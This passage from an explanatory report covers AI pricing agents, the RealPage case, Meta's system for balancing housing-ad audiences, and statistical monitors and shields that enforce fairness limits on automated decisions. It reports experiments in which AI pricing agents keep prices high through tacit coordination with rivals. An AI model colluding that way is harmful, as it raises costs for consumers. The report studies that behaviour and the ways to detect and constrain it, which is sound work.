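In the German study, as in the experiments, high prices depended on how both rivals set them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, replacing one patient agent with a short-sighted one cut the excess by more than half. But the comparison is loose, because the petrol stations used older software whose workings the researchers couldn't inspect, and a station without it presumably had people setting its prices.

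RealPage, a US company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential lease data that the software used to recommend rents to all of them. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025, and the department published the proposed judgment in the *Federal Register* in early 2026. It would stop the software from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and would allow training on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. A judge still had to decide then whether the settlement was in the public interest. In a separate case brought by renters, the landlord Greystar and 25 other companies agreed in 2025 to pay more than $140 million.

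The parties settled before trial, so neither settlement establishes that the software raised rents. Antitrust law also generally requires an agreement between competitors. The government could point to landlords who knowingly shared data through one supplier, but Fish and colleagues' agents shared only their public prices. Companies still can't count on that as a defence. Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice said "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

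Keppo and colleagues say their data experiment supports the government's theory that shared data enables coordination. However, they took price histories away from only one of the two sellers, whereas the settlement would restrict confidential data for every landlord who uses the software. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which Q-learning agents colluded even though they couldn't see each other's prices. Whether restricting everyone's data would lower rents is still unknown.

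### What keeps prices high

The experiments can establish that a change in the prompt, the data or the penalties moves prices, because researchers change one thing at a time. They can't show that the software in a real market works the same way. The German study measures real margins but can't show how the software raised them. Stations might have matched each other's price changes faster, learned not to undercut, or used similar programs from one supplier.

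Even in the experiments, the cause of the high prices is uncertain. The usual explanation is that sellers don't cut prices because they expect retaliation. But Fish and colleagues found that their agents lowered prices only slightly when a rival did. Garra reports their estimates for the higher-priced prompt, in which a price cut of 0.10 led the rival to charge about 0.01 less in the next round and about 0.02 less eventually. At that rate, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would earn about 39 a round instead of 33.7. The estimates come mostly from small price changes, so a large cut might provoke a stronger response.

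Lee found little retaliation either. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude lowered their prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Agents may therefore keep prices high to avoid price wars that would rarely happen, or because they stop trying lower prices once profits look acceptable. Fish and colleagues have some causal evidence for the first explanation, since adding a sentence about avoiding price wars to an agent's plans raised its prices.

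The right remedy depends on whether agents keep prices high because of the threat of retaliation or because they have stopped experimenting. Hiding rivals' prices could weaken the threat, because a seller could then cut its price without being noticed. It would do little about agents that have stopped experimenting. A new competitor or a charge on high prices might be needed to get them to experiment again.

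## Meta's housing ads: a deployed system trained to an aggregate target

Researchers have tried remedies for high prices mostly in simulated markets. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has applied a different aggregate constraint to ads shown to real users. Under a settlement with the US government, it trained a system to keep the audience of each housing ad close to a target mix, and a court supervised the results.

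### The complaint and the settlement

The government sued Meta in June 2022 over who saw housing ads on Facebook, after an investigation by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms used information related to users' sex and race to predict which ads were relevant to them. As a result, the people who saw a housing ad differed by sex and race from the people the advertiser had asked to reach. Meta denied wrongdoing.

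Small differences in predicted click rates can have a large effect on who sees an ad, because Meta fills each ad slot by auction. Suppose a landlord offers $10 per click, and Meta predicts that 1% of men and 0.9% of women would click. Showing the ad to a man is then worth 10 cents, and showing it to a woman is worth 9 cents. If the best rival ad is always worth 9.5 cents, every man sees the landlord's ad and no woman does. Real predictions vary from person to person, which weakens the effect. No single impression (one display of an ad to one person) looks discriminatory, because the most valuable ad won each auction. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect who sees an ad even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or zip code.

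The court approved a settlement within a week. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023. That October, Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta had extended it to US employment and credit ads.

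### How the target measures an audience

Meta calculates three things for each ad:

1. The eligible ratio is each group's share of the people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen ads on Meta. Each person counts in proportion to the number of impressions they received in the past 30 days.
2. The delivery ratio is each group's share of the ad's own impressions.
3. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios. (Statisticians use the word for something else.)

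*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen et al., 2025) gives an example in which men and women each make up 0.5 of the eligible audience, but men receive 0.4 of the impressions and women 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would close the gap.

The weights affect what counts as balanced. If 100 eligible men each saw 30 ads last month and 100 eligible women each saw 20, the eligible ratio is 0.6 to 0.4. Imana and colleagues understand the weights to include ads of every kind. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, describes them as counting only housing ads in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). If Guidehouse is right, any past skew in who saw housing ads would carry over into the target.

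A variance of 10%, the main limit in the settlement, still allows large gaps. In the example above, men see the ad at two-thirds the rate of women, which would fail a four-fifths test. Small groups have even less protection. If a group makes up 8% of the eligible audience, an ad that reaches none of them can have a variance of just 8%. Since Meta measures gender and race separately, an ad shown only to Black men and white women could have no variance on either.

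The target does avoid one weakness of averages. Meta measures the variance of each ad separately, so an ad that mostly men see can't offset one that mostly women see.

### How the system changes bids

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system that they built at Meta. It works as follows:

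1. When a housing ad enters an auction, a small neural network called a controller receives a numerical summary of the user's activity. It also receives the direction of the ad's latest measured gap for each group, meaning whether the group has had too many or too few impressions.
2. The controller decides whether to raise the advertiser's bid for this user.
3. If it does, the system multiplies the bid by a fixed factor, chosen so that the ad would move to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. In one version, the system lowers the bid whenever the controller doesn't raise it, by enough to send the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.
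4. The auction then runs as usual. After a set number of impressions, Meta updates the measurement, with added noise to protect users' privacy.

The summary of a user's activity excludes gender, race and anything calculated from them. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes, but the controller receives only aggregate measurements based on these.

The controller receives only the direction of the gap, so an ad one percentage point off its target gets the same correction as an ad 20 points off. A shadow price, by contrast, would keep rising while the gap persisted.

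One controller handles gender and another handles race, and the system raises a bid only if both controllers output a raise. Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too few white users. If both controllers' outputs were correct for every user, the system would raise bids only for white women. The version that also lowers bids would lower them for everyone else, including Black women and white men, who each belong to one underserved group. This version may therefore lower bids more often than it raises them.

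### How Meta trained the controllers

Timmaraju and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because the feedback is delayed, noisy and available only for groups of decisions. The lender with one penalty at the end of the year had the same problem.

To create training data, Timmaraju and colleagues replayed logged auctions in a simulator, raised bids at random and sorted the resulting impressions into batches. The reward for a batch is the number of impressions to underserved groups minus the number to overserved groups. If women are underserved and a batch of ten impressions reaches seven women and three men, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4.

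The controller then has to work out which users added 1 and which subtracted 1. It gives each situation S, which combines a user's summary with the current gaps, a score f(S). Training adjusts the network so that the scores in each batch of k impressions add up to the batch's reward R:

f(S₁) + f(S₂) + … + f(Sₖ) ≈ R.

The network can learn little about any one user from a single batch. But over many batches, some patterns of activity appear more often when the reward is high, and the network learns to score them higher. Timmaraju and colleagues also trained on a mirrored copy of every batch, with the underserved and overserved groups swapped, so that the controller would learn to correct gaps in both directions. After training, a positive score from the controller counts as a vote to raise the bid.

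To predict these rewards, the network has to learn, in effect, to infer gender or race from activity. The controller's decisions therefore depend on the group even though its input leaves the group out. If they didn't, the controller couldn't change the groups' shares.

The problem is easier than most constrained decision problems in that raising a bid doesn't affect who opens the app next, so the controller doesn't need to plan ahead. But the reward has no term for how many people see the ad or how much the advertiser pays to reach them.

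Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions, first in the simulator and then on live ads for two weeks. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%.

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

Both versions did worse on live ads. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute this to the extra infrastructure that live ads require and to differences between the simulator and real auctions.

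### Coverage targets and the official review

Under the settlement, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on coverage targets, which set the share of housing ads whose variance had to be at or below 5% or 10%, so some ads could exceed the limit. The targets rose in stages during 2023. The table gives the final targets, with the coverage Meta reported for January to April 2024 in brackets.

| Variance limit | Ads with over 1,000 impressions | Ads with at least 300 impressions |
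|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% (95.5%) | 90.2% (94.2%) |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% (87.5%) | 78.3% (84.2%) |
| Race, 10% | 81.0% (82.9%) | 80.1% (81.4%) |
| Race, 5% | 61.0% (64.3%) | 56.8% (59.5%) |

One reason to set a looser target for ads with few impressions is that chance affects their variance more. If 300 impressions went to random members of an audience split evenly by gender, the gender variance would exceed 5% about 8% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, it would do so about 0.2% of the time.

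Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and got the same figures as Meta for all eight results. This confirms Meta's final calculation but not the totals, because Guidehouse had no records of individual impressions. To check the earlier steps, it created an artificial dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 ads and compared Meta's processing of it with its own. That test can reveal a mistake in the method, but it can't establish that Meta's real impression counts were right. Imana and colleagues add that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on costs. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent.

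Guidehouse found problems in the data, including samples that were too small and ads that Meta had left out. When it put the missing ads back and counted the doubtful ones as failures, race coverage at the 10% limit for ads with at least 300 impressions fell from 81.4% to 80.3%, still above the target of 80.1%. The results also depend on how Meta estimates race. In the made-up data, coverage changed with the minimum probability at which Meta's method assigned a person an estimated race. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% as standard practice.

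### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. Advertisers have to declare housing ads, so the researchers couldn't run a real housing ad without the system. Instead, they took ads for things such as golf, a hair product, universities and insurance, and ran each one once with a housing declaration and once without. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget.

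The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, which include race and gender. Meta tells advertisers which regions an ad's viewers live in but not their race, so Imana and colleagues included only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. Six ads, two attributes and three audiences gave 36 pairs of campaigns.

Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs.

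Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery ratio of the ads that ran with the system as the baseline for these figures. This makes the system look better, because those ads will tend to be close to their own average. But Black voters made up about 43% of the accounts that Meta matched to the uploaded lists, which supports the estimated eligible ratio of 42%.

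With the system on, however, the average number of different people who saw an ad fell by 9.82%, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. The two copies of each ad went to different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers could explain some of the difference in any one pair. The audit also doesn't show whether people saw fewer housing ads overall, because another landlord's ad may have filled some of the slots these ads lost.

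The system seemed to do little for employment and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the hair-product ad's impressions went to Black users. This share fell to 43% or 44% when Imana and colleagues declared the ad as housing, but was still 55% to 60% when they declared it as employment or credit. The test used only one ad with three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a looser standard, or a weaker version of the system, where it had no legally binding target.

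### Meeting the target without widening access

A company can sometimes improve a measured total without improving what the total is supposed to represent. Imana and colleagues identify three ways the settlement allows this, but they don't show that Meta deliberately exploited any of them.

The target is based on impressions, not the number of people reached. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half men and half women, and the ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Its variance by gender is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. Measuring variance by the number of different people reached would fix this.

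The coverage targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. For race, 19% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit, and 39% may exceed the 5% limit. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analyzed about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of these ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3%. Housing ads may have a different distribution of sizes, but a company could in principle meet the targets while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Separate targets for small and large ads would prevent this.

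Finally, the target permits levelling down, or making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off. Suppose an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, once each, from an evenly split eligible audience. Showing it to 200 more women brings the variance to zero. Withholding it from 200 men does too, but that helps no women and means 200 fewer people see the ad. Similarly, the lender could fix its approval ratio by withdrawing loans from group A.

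The audit found signs of levelling down in practice. In four of the six pairs for the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it when the system was on. This could easily happen without anyone at Meta intending it, because the system often lowers bids and its reward ignores reach. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the system not reduce an ad's total impressions. This would add a limit on a sum to the existing limit on a distribution. The new limit would have to count people instead of impressions, or the system could meet it by showing the ad repeatedly to the same users.

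### A cheaper way to balance an audience

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Across 36 comparisons, these campaigns usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Balancing the audience therefore doesn't require the higher cost of Meta's system.

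Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal audiences, however, because some groups cost more to reach. The method also selects people openly by race and gender, which the settlement prevents housing advertisers from doing. Meta could split the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already makes. But it would then be using a person's estimated race to decide which campaign they can see, which the current system avoids doing directly. The experiment tested the method's cost and reach, but not its legality.

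### After court oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse and mentions no extension. As of July 2026, Meta's announcement of the system had not been updated since December 2023. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system or what target it uses.

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. An executive order set this policy in April 2025, and HUD has since prioritised claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June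 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

For housing, the main change was still a proposal in August 2026. In January, HUD had proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act, the law at issue in the Meta case. HUD (2026) then proposed similar cuts to its rules for organisations it funds. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the plan, quotes HUD Secretary Scott Turner as wanting to send these protections to "the ash heap of history".

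HUD argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race, and so to treat people differently because of their race. The objection applies fairly directly to Meta's system, which exists to balance audiences. A defender could reply that the system corrects a skew that Meta's own algorithms introduced, and that the controller never receives anyone's race. But training rewards the controller for inferring race from activity, which weakens the second point.

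Deleting the rules wouldn't end disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that plaintiffs can bring them under the Fair Housing Act. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that HUD leaves such claims to the courts rather than calling them invalid. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including housing and lending, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

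The next case like Meta's may therefore come from a state or a private group. A private group would start without HUD's investigative powers, so it might first have to buy test ads, as Imana and colleagues did, to find out who sees them.

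## Monitors and shields for one stream of decisions

A private organization that buys test ads sees only a small sample of what a company's system does. A lender that checks its own agent has a complete log, knows each applicant's group and can choose a metric in advance. It can use the log to run a monitor, which estimates the metric as decisions arrive without changing them, or a shield, which changes some decisions to keep the metric within a limit.

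### Counting decisions and estimating tendencies

An approval rate can describe past decisions or the agent's tendency to approve. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) separates the two by modelling each decision as a coin toss, where the coin's bias is the probability of approval. Unlike the number of past approvals, the bias can't be observed.

If a limit applies to this year's decisions, counting them is enough. The lender's ratio of 0.70 describes the 1,000 decisions themselves, so it needs no statistical test. The agent's tendency matters when the lender wants to know whether the gap was due to chance or will continue.

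*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that calculates rates from recorded decisions and raises an alarm whenever they meet a condition the user has written, such as a gap of more than 0.1 between two groups' approval rates. The researchers ran it on moderation decisions that the Google Play Store reported to a public EU database in December 2025. Automated systems made over 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends.

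Early alarms based on raw rates mean little, because chance often produces a large gap between small groups. FairMon can pull rates from small samples towards a preset value, which reduces these alarms but sets no upper limit on how often false alarms occur.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the lender runs it once. If the lender runs it after every decision, each run adds another chance of a false alarm. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that ten such tests on a growing sample give a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and 1,000 tests give a 53% chance. If testing never stops, a false alarm is certain.

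Cano and colleagues call a monitor pointwise sound if its interval contains the true value with the stated probability at any one moment. A uniformly sound monitor is right at every moment at once with that probability. If the approval probability is fixed but unknown, and δ is the permitted chance of error, the margins after t decisions are

- pointwise: √(ln(2/δ) / 2t)
- uniform: √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t).

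With δ = 0.05, these give the following margins.

| Decisions | Margin valid at one chosen moment | Margin valid at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 | ±0.282 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | ±0.094 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | ±0.031 |

A lender that wants to look whenever it likes therefore needs roughly five times as many decisions for the same precision.

Another test, based on betting, also stays valid however often the lender checks the data. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Ben Chugg and colleagues applied this to fairness audits in 2023. The monitor bets imaginary money, starting with $1, on a game that is fair only if the groups have equal approval rates, and raises an alarm if the money reaches $20.

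For example, the monitor could pair each applicant from group A with one from group B and stake 30% of its money on each pair. It wins the stake if the agent approves only the applicant from group A, loses it if the agent approves only the one from group B, and otherwise keeps its money. With the lender's approval rates of 60% and 42%, it wins 34.8% of the time and loses 16.8% of the time. On average, it would reach $20 after about 100 pairs, which is a fifth of the year's applicants.

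Showing that the agent's tendency violates the four-fifths rule takes much longer. A similar game with a well-chosen stake needs nearly 700 pairs, but the lender gets only 500 a year. The lender can be sure by March that the agent favours group A, and can calculate in December that the year's ratio was below 0.8, and still lack strong evidence that the underlying ratio is below 0.8.

### When the system changes

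The margins above assume that the approval probability never changes. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for a quantity that shifts with each decision, such as the gap between two groups' average credit scores. A repayment that raises the borrower's score by one point raises the average of their group of N people by 1/N.

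The monitor tracks these changes and subtracts them from each new observation. Suppose a group of 100 people has made 40 repayments and had 10 defaults, so its average score has risen by 0.3. If the next applicant has a score of 6, the monitor records 5.7 as evidence about the starting average. It then adds 0.3 to its estimate of the starting average to get the current one.

Successive observations depend on one another, because an early repayment affects which scores appear later. Henzinger and colleagues therefore use error bounds for martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value, given the past, equals the current one. The method doesn't require knowing the lender's policy, but it does require knowing how much each event changes the average. If a refusal also lowers people's scores and the monitor doesn't account for that, its estimate will drift from the true value.

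Cano and colleagues bring such results together to show what a monitor can learn from a single run.

| What the monitor can assume about the approval probability | What it can estimate, besides the approval rate so far |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not the long-run approval rate |
| It never changes | The probability itself, and so past, present and future tendencies |
| It switches at random between a few settings, and the monitor sees which is in use | The tendency now or a fixed number of decisions ahead |
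| It switches in the same way, but the monitor can't see the setting | The long-run average, if the monitor knows how quickly the starting point stops mattering |
| Each decision changes it by a known amount | The current probability and its average to date |

The proof for the first row uses an agent that refuses its first k applicants and approves everyone after that. A log of only refusals, however long, could come from such an agent with a large enough k or from one that always refuses, so the monitor can't rule out either.

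Hidden settings make estimates much less precise. Suppose an agent has a generous setting that approves 90% of applicants and a strict one that approves 10%, and rarely switches between them. A monitor that assumes a fixed probability will report a bias with high confidence, although the long-run approval rate is 50%. The corrected margin in *Algorithmic Fairness* is 3√τ times as wide, where τ measures how many decisions it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. If τ is 100, the margin is 30 times as wide, so the monitor needs 900 times as many decisions to reach the same precision.

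### How a shield guarantees a total

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, designed a shield that keeps the gap between two groups' approval rates within a tolerance at a deadline. The designer computes it in advance:

1. Set up four counters, for the applicants and approvals in each group.
2. Choose a horizon, which is the number of decisions before the deadline, and a tolerance.
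3. Set a cost for each override, perhaps a higher one when the agent was more confident.
4. List every possible set of final counts. Those within the tolerance have a future cost of zero, and the rest have an infinite cost.
5. Work backwards from the deadline. For each earlier set of counts and each possible next applicant, find the cheaper of two options: keep the agent's decision, or override it and pay. The average over applicants is the future cost of that set of counts.

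In symbols, the future cost v of a history h is

v(h) = Σ P(x) × min{v(h, keep), v(h, override) + c},

where the sum runs over the possible next inputs x, each with its own override cost c. During operation, the shield looks up the cheaper option. It never takes a path that could end outside the tolerance, because that path has an infinite cost. The guarantee therefore holds in every run, whereas a CMDP usually limits only the average. A poor estimate of P makes overrides more expensive but doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as it treats no possible applicant as impossible.

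Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example with 50 job candidates and a tolerance of 0.2 for the gap between two groups' hiring rates. After 48 candidates, the company has hired 12 of 24 from group A and 17 of 24 from group B, a gap of 0.208. The next candidate is from group B, and the agent recommends hiring.

If the shield lets the agent hire the current candidate, it must later ensure that the last candidate is refused if from group B or hired if from group A. If it refuses the current candidate, any final decision is acceptable. Suppose the last candidate is equally likely to come from either group and the agent is equally likely to recommend hiring or refusing. Allowing the current hire then leads to an override half the time. The shield should refuse the current candidate only if the penalty for overriding the agent now is less than half the typical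 penalty for overriding it later.

Counters make the calculation manageable. A run of 100 decisions has about 4.6 million possible sets of counts, compared with 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of groups and decisions. Cano and colleagues computed such a shield in about a second with 30 megabytes of memory. But 1,000 decisions would give about 42 billion sets of counts, so a shield for the lender's whole year would take far more time and memory.

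A guarantee for every run can also force strange decisions in rare runs. Suppose the horizon is 100, the tolerance is 0.1, and the first 99 applicants all come from group A. If the last one comes from group B, that group's approval rate will be either 0 or 1. To stay within the tolerance, the shield must already have kept group A's rate at or below 0.1, or at or above 0.9.

### What the overrides cost

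Cano and colleagues tested shields on models trained with four standard datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. The gap in approval rates exceeded the tolerance in 44% of cases without a shield and in none with one. At a tolerance of 0.1, the average loss of accuracy was below 9% for every dataset and model.

Enforcing equality of opportunity caused a much larger loss. On the German credit data, the loss was 52% to 60% at a tolerance of 0.1, and Cano Córdoba reports 25% to 38% at 0.2. The decision comes before this shield receives the label for whether the applicant deserved approval, so the shield has to allow for either answer. A real lender would also face the selective labels problem.

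### Static and dynamic shields

Many limits apply repeatedly, for example every quarter. A static shield handles this by restarting the same plan with its counters at zero. Its decisions can then be fair in every quarter but unfair overall. Suppose 1 person from group A and 49 from group B apply in one period, and the agent refuses them all. In the next period, 49 from group A and 1 from group B apply, and the agent approves them all. The gap in approval rates is zero in each period, but over both periods the rates are 98% for group A and 2% for group B.

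A dynamic shield computes a new plan at the start of each period and includes all earlier decisions in its counts. Suppose a lender has made 1,000 decisions, 500 for each group, with approval rates of 0.5 and 0.35. It then switches on a shield for the next 100 applicants, 50 from each group. The approval rates already differ by 0.15, so what the shield has to do depends on the largest gap allowed.

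| Tolerance | Static shield, next 100 decisions | Dynamic shield, next 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Group A may get up to 10 more approvals than group B | Group A may get up to 35 more |
| 0.15 | Up to 7 more | Up to 7 more |
| 0.10 | Up to 5 more | Group B must get at least 20 more than group A |

At a tolerance of 0.20, the dynamic shield is less strict than the static shield because past decisions left some slack. At 0.10, it must make a large correction, while the static shield may leave the overall gap as high as 0.145. A lender that cares about the four-fifths rule should not choose 0.15 or 0.20, since approval rates of 0.5 and 0.35 differ by only 0.15 but have a ratio of 0.70, below the required 0.80. A shield with a single deadline can enforce the ratio directly, but the proofs for repeated periods cover only differences between rates.

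In tests with ten periods of 50 decisions, static shields met the limit on approval rates in 95.7% of cases and dynamic shields met it in all of them. Dynamic shields are guaranteed to do so only if enough people from both groups apply. If too few apply, the shield stops intervening until the next period.

### Energy shields

Both kinds of shield can leave the agent alone for a long time and then abruptly overrule it. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) instead make overrides random, with a probability that rises smoothly as the total moves away from a chosen point, called the pivot. They borrow the term "energy" from physics for the curve that sets this probability.

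Suppose two advertisers bid equally and should each get half of the slots, but the agent gives 65% of them to advertiser A. Under one possible curve, the shield overrides a decision for A with probability 4 × (A's share − 0.5)², which is 4% when A's share is 0.6 and 16% when it is 0.7. The share would settle at about 0.615 rather than 0.5, because the override probability falls to zero as the share approaches 0.5.

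To bring A's share to 0.5, the designer has to put the pivot below 0.5 and choose a curve that overrides 23% of decisions for A when the share is exactly 0.5. The shield then changes 15% of all decisions in the long run, which is the minimum possible because A's share has to fall by 15 percentage points. For group fairness, the shield tracks the gap between two approval rates in the same way.

This gives up certainty at a deadline, but guarantees that the share converges to the target in the long run and that, after an initial period, it stays within a wider tolerance with high probability. The general bound for the second guarantee is loose. For a tolerance of 0.1 on either side of the target, the bound on the chance of being outside at decision t is 2e^(−t/3200), which falls below 5% only after about 12,000 decisions. Cano and colleagues therefore calculate exact probabilities for earlier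 decisions. The share still converges if the shield has to estimate the agent's fixed tendency as it goes, but if that tendency keeps changing, the shield can guarantee only a range.

They compared the shields in 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method, with 500 people in each run.

| Shield | Average final gap | Average overrides per 500 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.026 | 24.7 (4.9%) |
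| Static | 0.036 | 23.5 (4.7%) |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 5.9 (1.2%) |

The dynamic shield only had to keep the gap within 0.15, while the energy shield also aimed for a long-run gap of at most 0.075. The energy shield's smaller gap therefore partly reflects its stricter target, and a lender that needs only 0.15 can use the dynamic shield, with about a quarter as many overrides. The energy shield also didn't always reach its target within 500 decisions. For one model on the German credit data, it averaged fewer than one override per run and finished with a gap of 0.095.

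### The timing objection

A shield can treat similar people differently because of when they applied. In Cano Córdoba's example, if the shield lets the company hire the 49th candidate and the 50th is also from group B, it must refuse the 50th, even if the two have identical qualifications. The 50th candidate is refused because of 49 earlier decisions that benefited other people.

One reply is that a well-designed shield plans ahead. Because it takes future overrides into account, it will often reverse a borderline decision early instead of a clear one at the end. Energy shields go further by making the chance of an override depend on the size of the gap, not on how close the deadline is. But this partly replaces the arbitrary effect of timing with randomness, so two identical applicants on the same morning can get different answers.

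Some inconsistency between decisions is unavoidable, because a guarantee about the actual total requires some decisions to depend on earlier ones. This justifies letting decisions depend somewhat on timing, but it doesn't justify a rush of overrides in December.

The best solution is an agent that rarely needs overriding. On the income data, with gender as the protected attribute, the dynamic shield made 10.4 overrides per 500 decisions when the agent's training ignored fairness, and 1.6 when the training penalized unequal approval rates. A lender could also use a monitor to detect a gap in approval rates, find that short credit histories are causing it, and change that criterion for all later applicants. The shield would then have to correct only the remaining gap. Where a person makes the final decision, *Fairness Shields* suggests correcting the AI's recommendation before that person sees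 it. Overrides that depend on someone's group may in any case be illegal in lending or hiring.

### What the guarantees leave out

A shield guarantees a property of its counters, so if the group labels are wrong, the property may not hold for the real groups. Suppose two groups are the same size and the log records a random 10% of each as members of the other. The recorded gap is then 80% of the real one, so when a monitor reports a gap of 0.10, the real gap is 0.125.

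The guarantee also covers only the specified metric. A shield for approval rates doesn't prevent group B from getting smaller loans or higher interest rates. It can also meet its limit by approving fewer applicants from the favoured group, unless the penalties for overriding decisions discourage that.

Finally, each shield monitors only one stream. In the earlier example with two lenders, shields with a tolerance of 0.1 would not have intervened at either one, although the gap across both was 0.18.

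## Monitoring across many instances and operators

Suppose 50 companies use the same model to decide applications, and at each of them it approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting this gap needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

decisions per group, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal curve that match those two error rates. If the companies together make 400 decisions per group, each has only eight. A typical company approves about five of its eight applicants from group A and four from group B, which looks like nothing at all.

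With such small numbers, a gap is significant under an exact test only if it reaches five approvals, such as seven against two. A gap that large occurs at about 3% of companies, and it would occur at about 2% if both groups had a 50% chance of approval. An alarm at one company is therefore almost no evidence that the groups' chances differ. But the pooled record has about 240 approvals in group A and 200 in group B, a gap of 2.9 standard errors.

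However, simply adding up the decisions can mislead. In the earlier example with two lenders, the combined ratio was low mainly because group B applied to the stricter lender. A monitor can find a fault in the model itself by comparing the groups within each company and then adding up the differences. If approval had nothing to do with group, group B would get half of each company's approvals, or 4.4 on average, but it gets 4. The shortfall of 0.4 is too small to detect at one company, but over 50 companies it adds up to 20 approvals, or about 2.8 standard deviations.

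### What pooling requires

Hiring has the same problem. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, note that the worst effects of a biased hiring agent may appear only when someone looks across companies. To do that, a monitor needs four things:

- **A link from each decision to a model and an operator.** Without the operator's name, nobody can compare groups within each company.
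- **A shared description of outcomes.** If one company records a referral to a human as a refusal and another leaves it out, their approval rates aren't comparable. The same goes for group categories.
- **Someone entitled to see the data.** Chan and colleagues give a precedent from finance, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.
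- **Protection for the people in the records.**

The pooled test needs only the number of applications and approvals in each group at each company, or 200 numbers in all. But if a company reports no approvals among eight applicants, anyone who knows that one of them applied also learns that the person was not approved.

Differential privacy can protect applicants, but who adds the noise strongly affects how easily the monitor can detect a gap in approvals. Suppose there are 400 decisions per group and the privacy loss is 0.1 per count, as in the earlier diabetes example. If a trusted body adds up the exact counts and then adds noise to the two approval totals, the gap falls from 2.9 standard errors to 1.6, so the monitor needs more decisions. With 4,000 per group, the gap would be about eight standard errors. If each company instead adds noise to its own counts before sharing them, the gap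 at 400 per group is only 0.3 standard errors. Companies therefore have to trust someone with their exact counts or use cryptography that reveals only the sum of those counts.

### One developer's view of its own users

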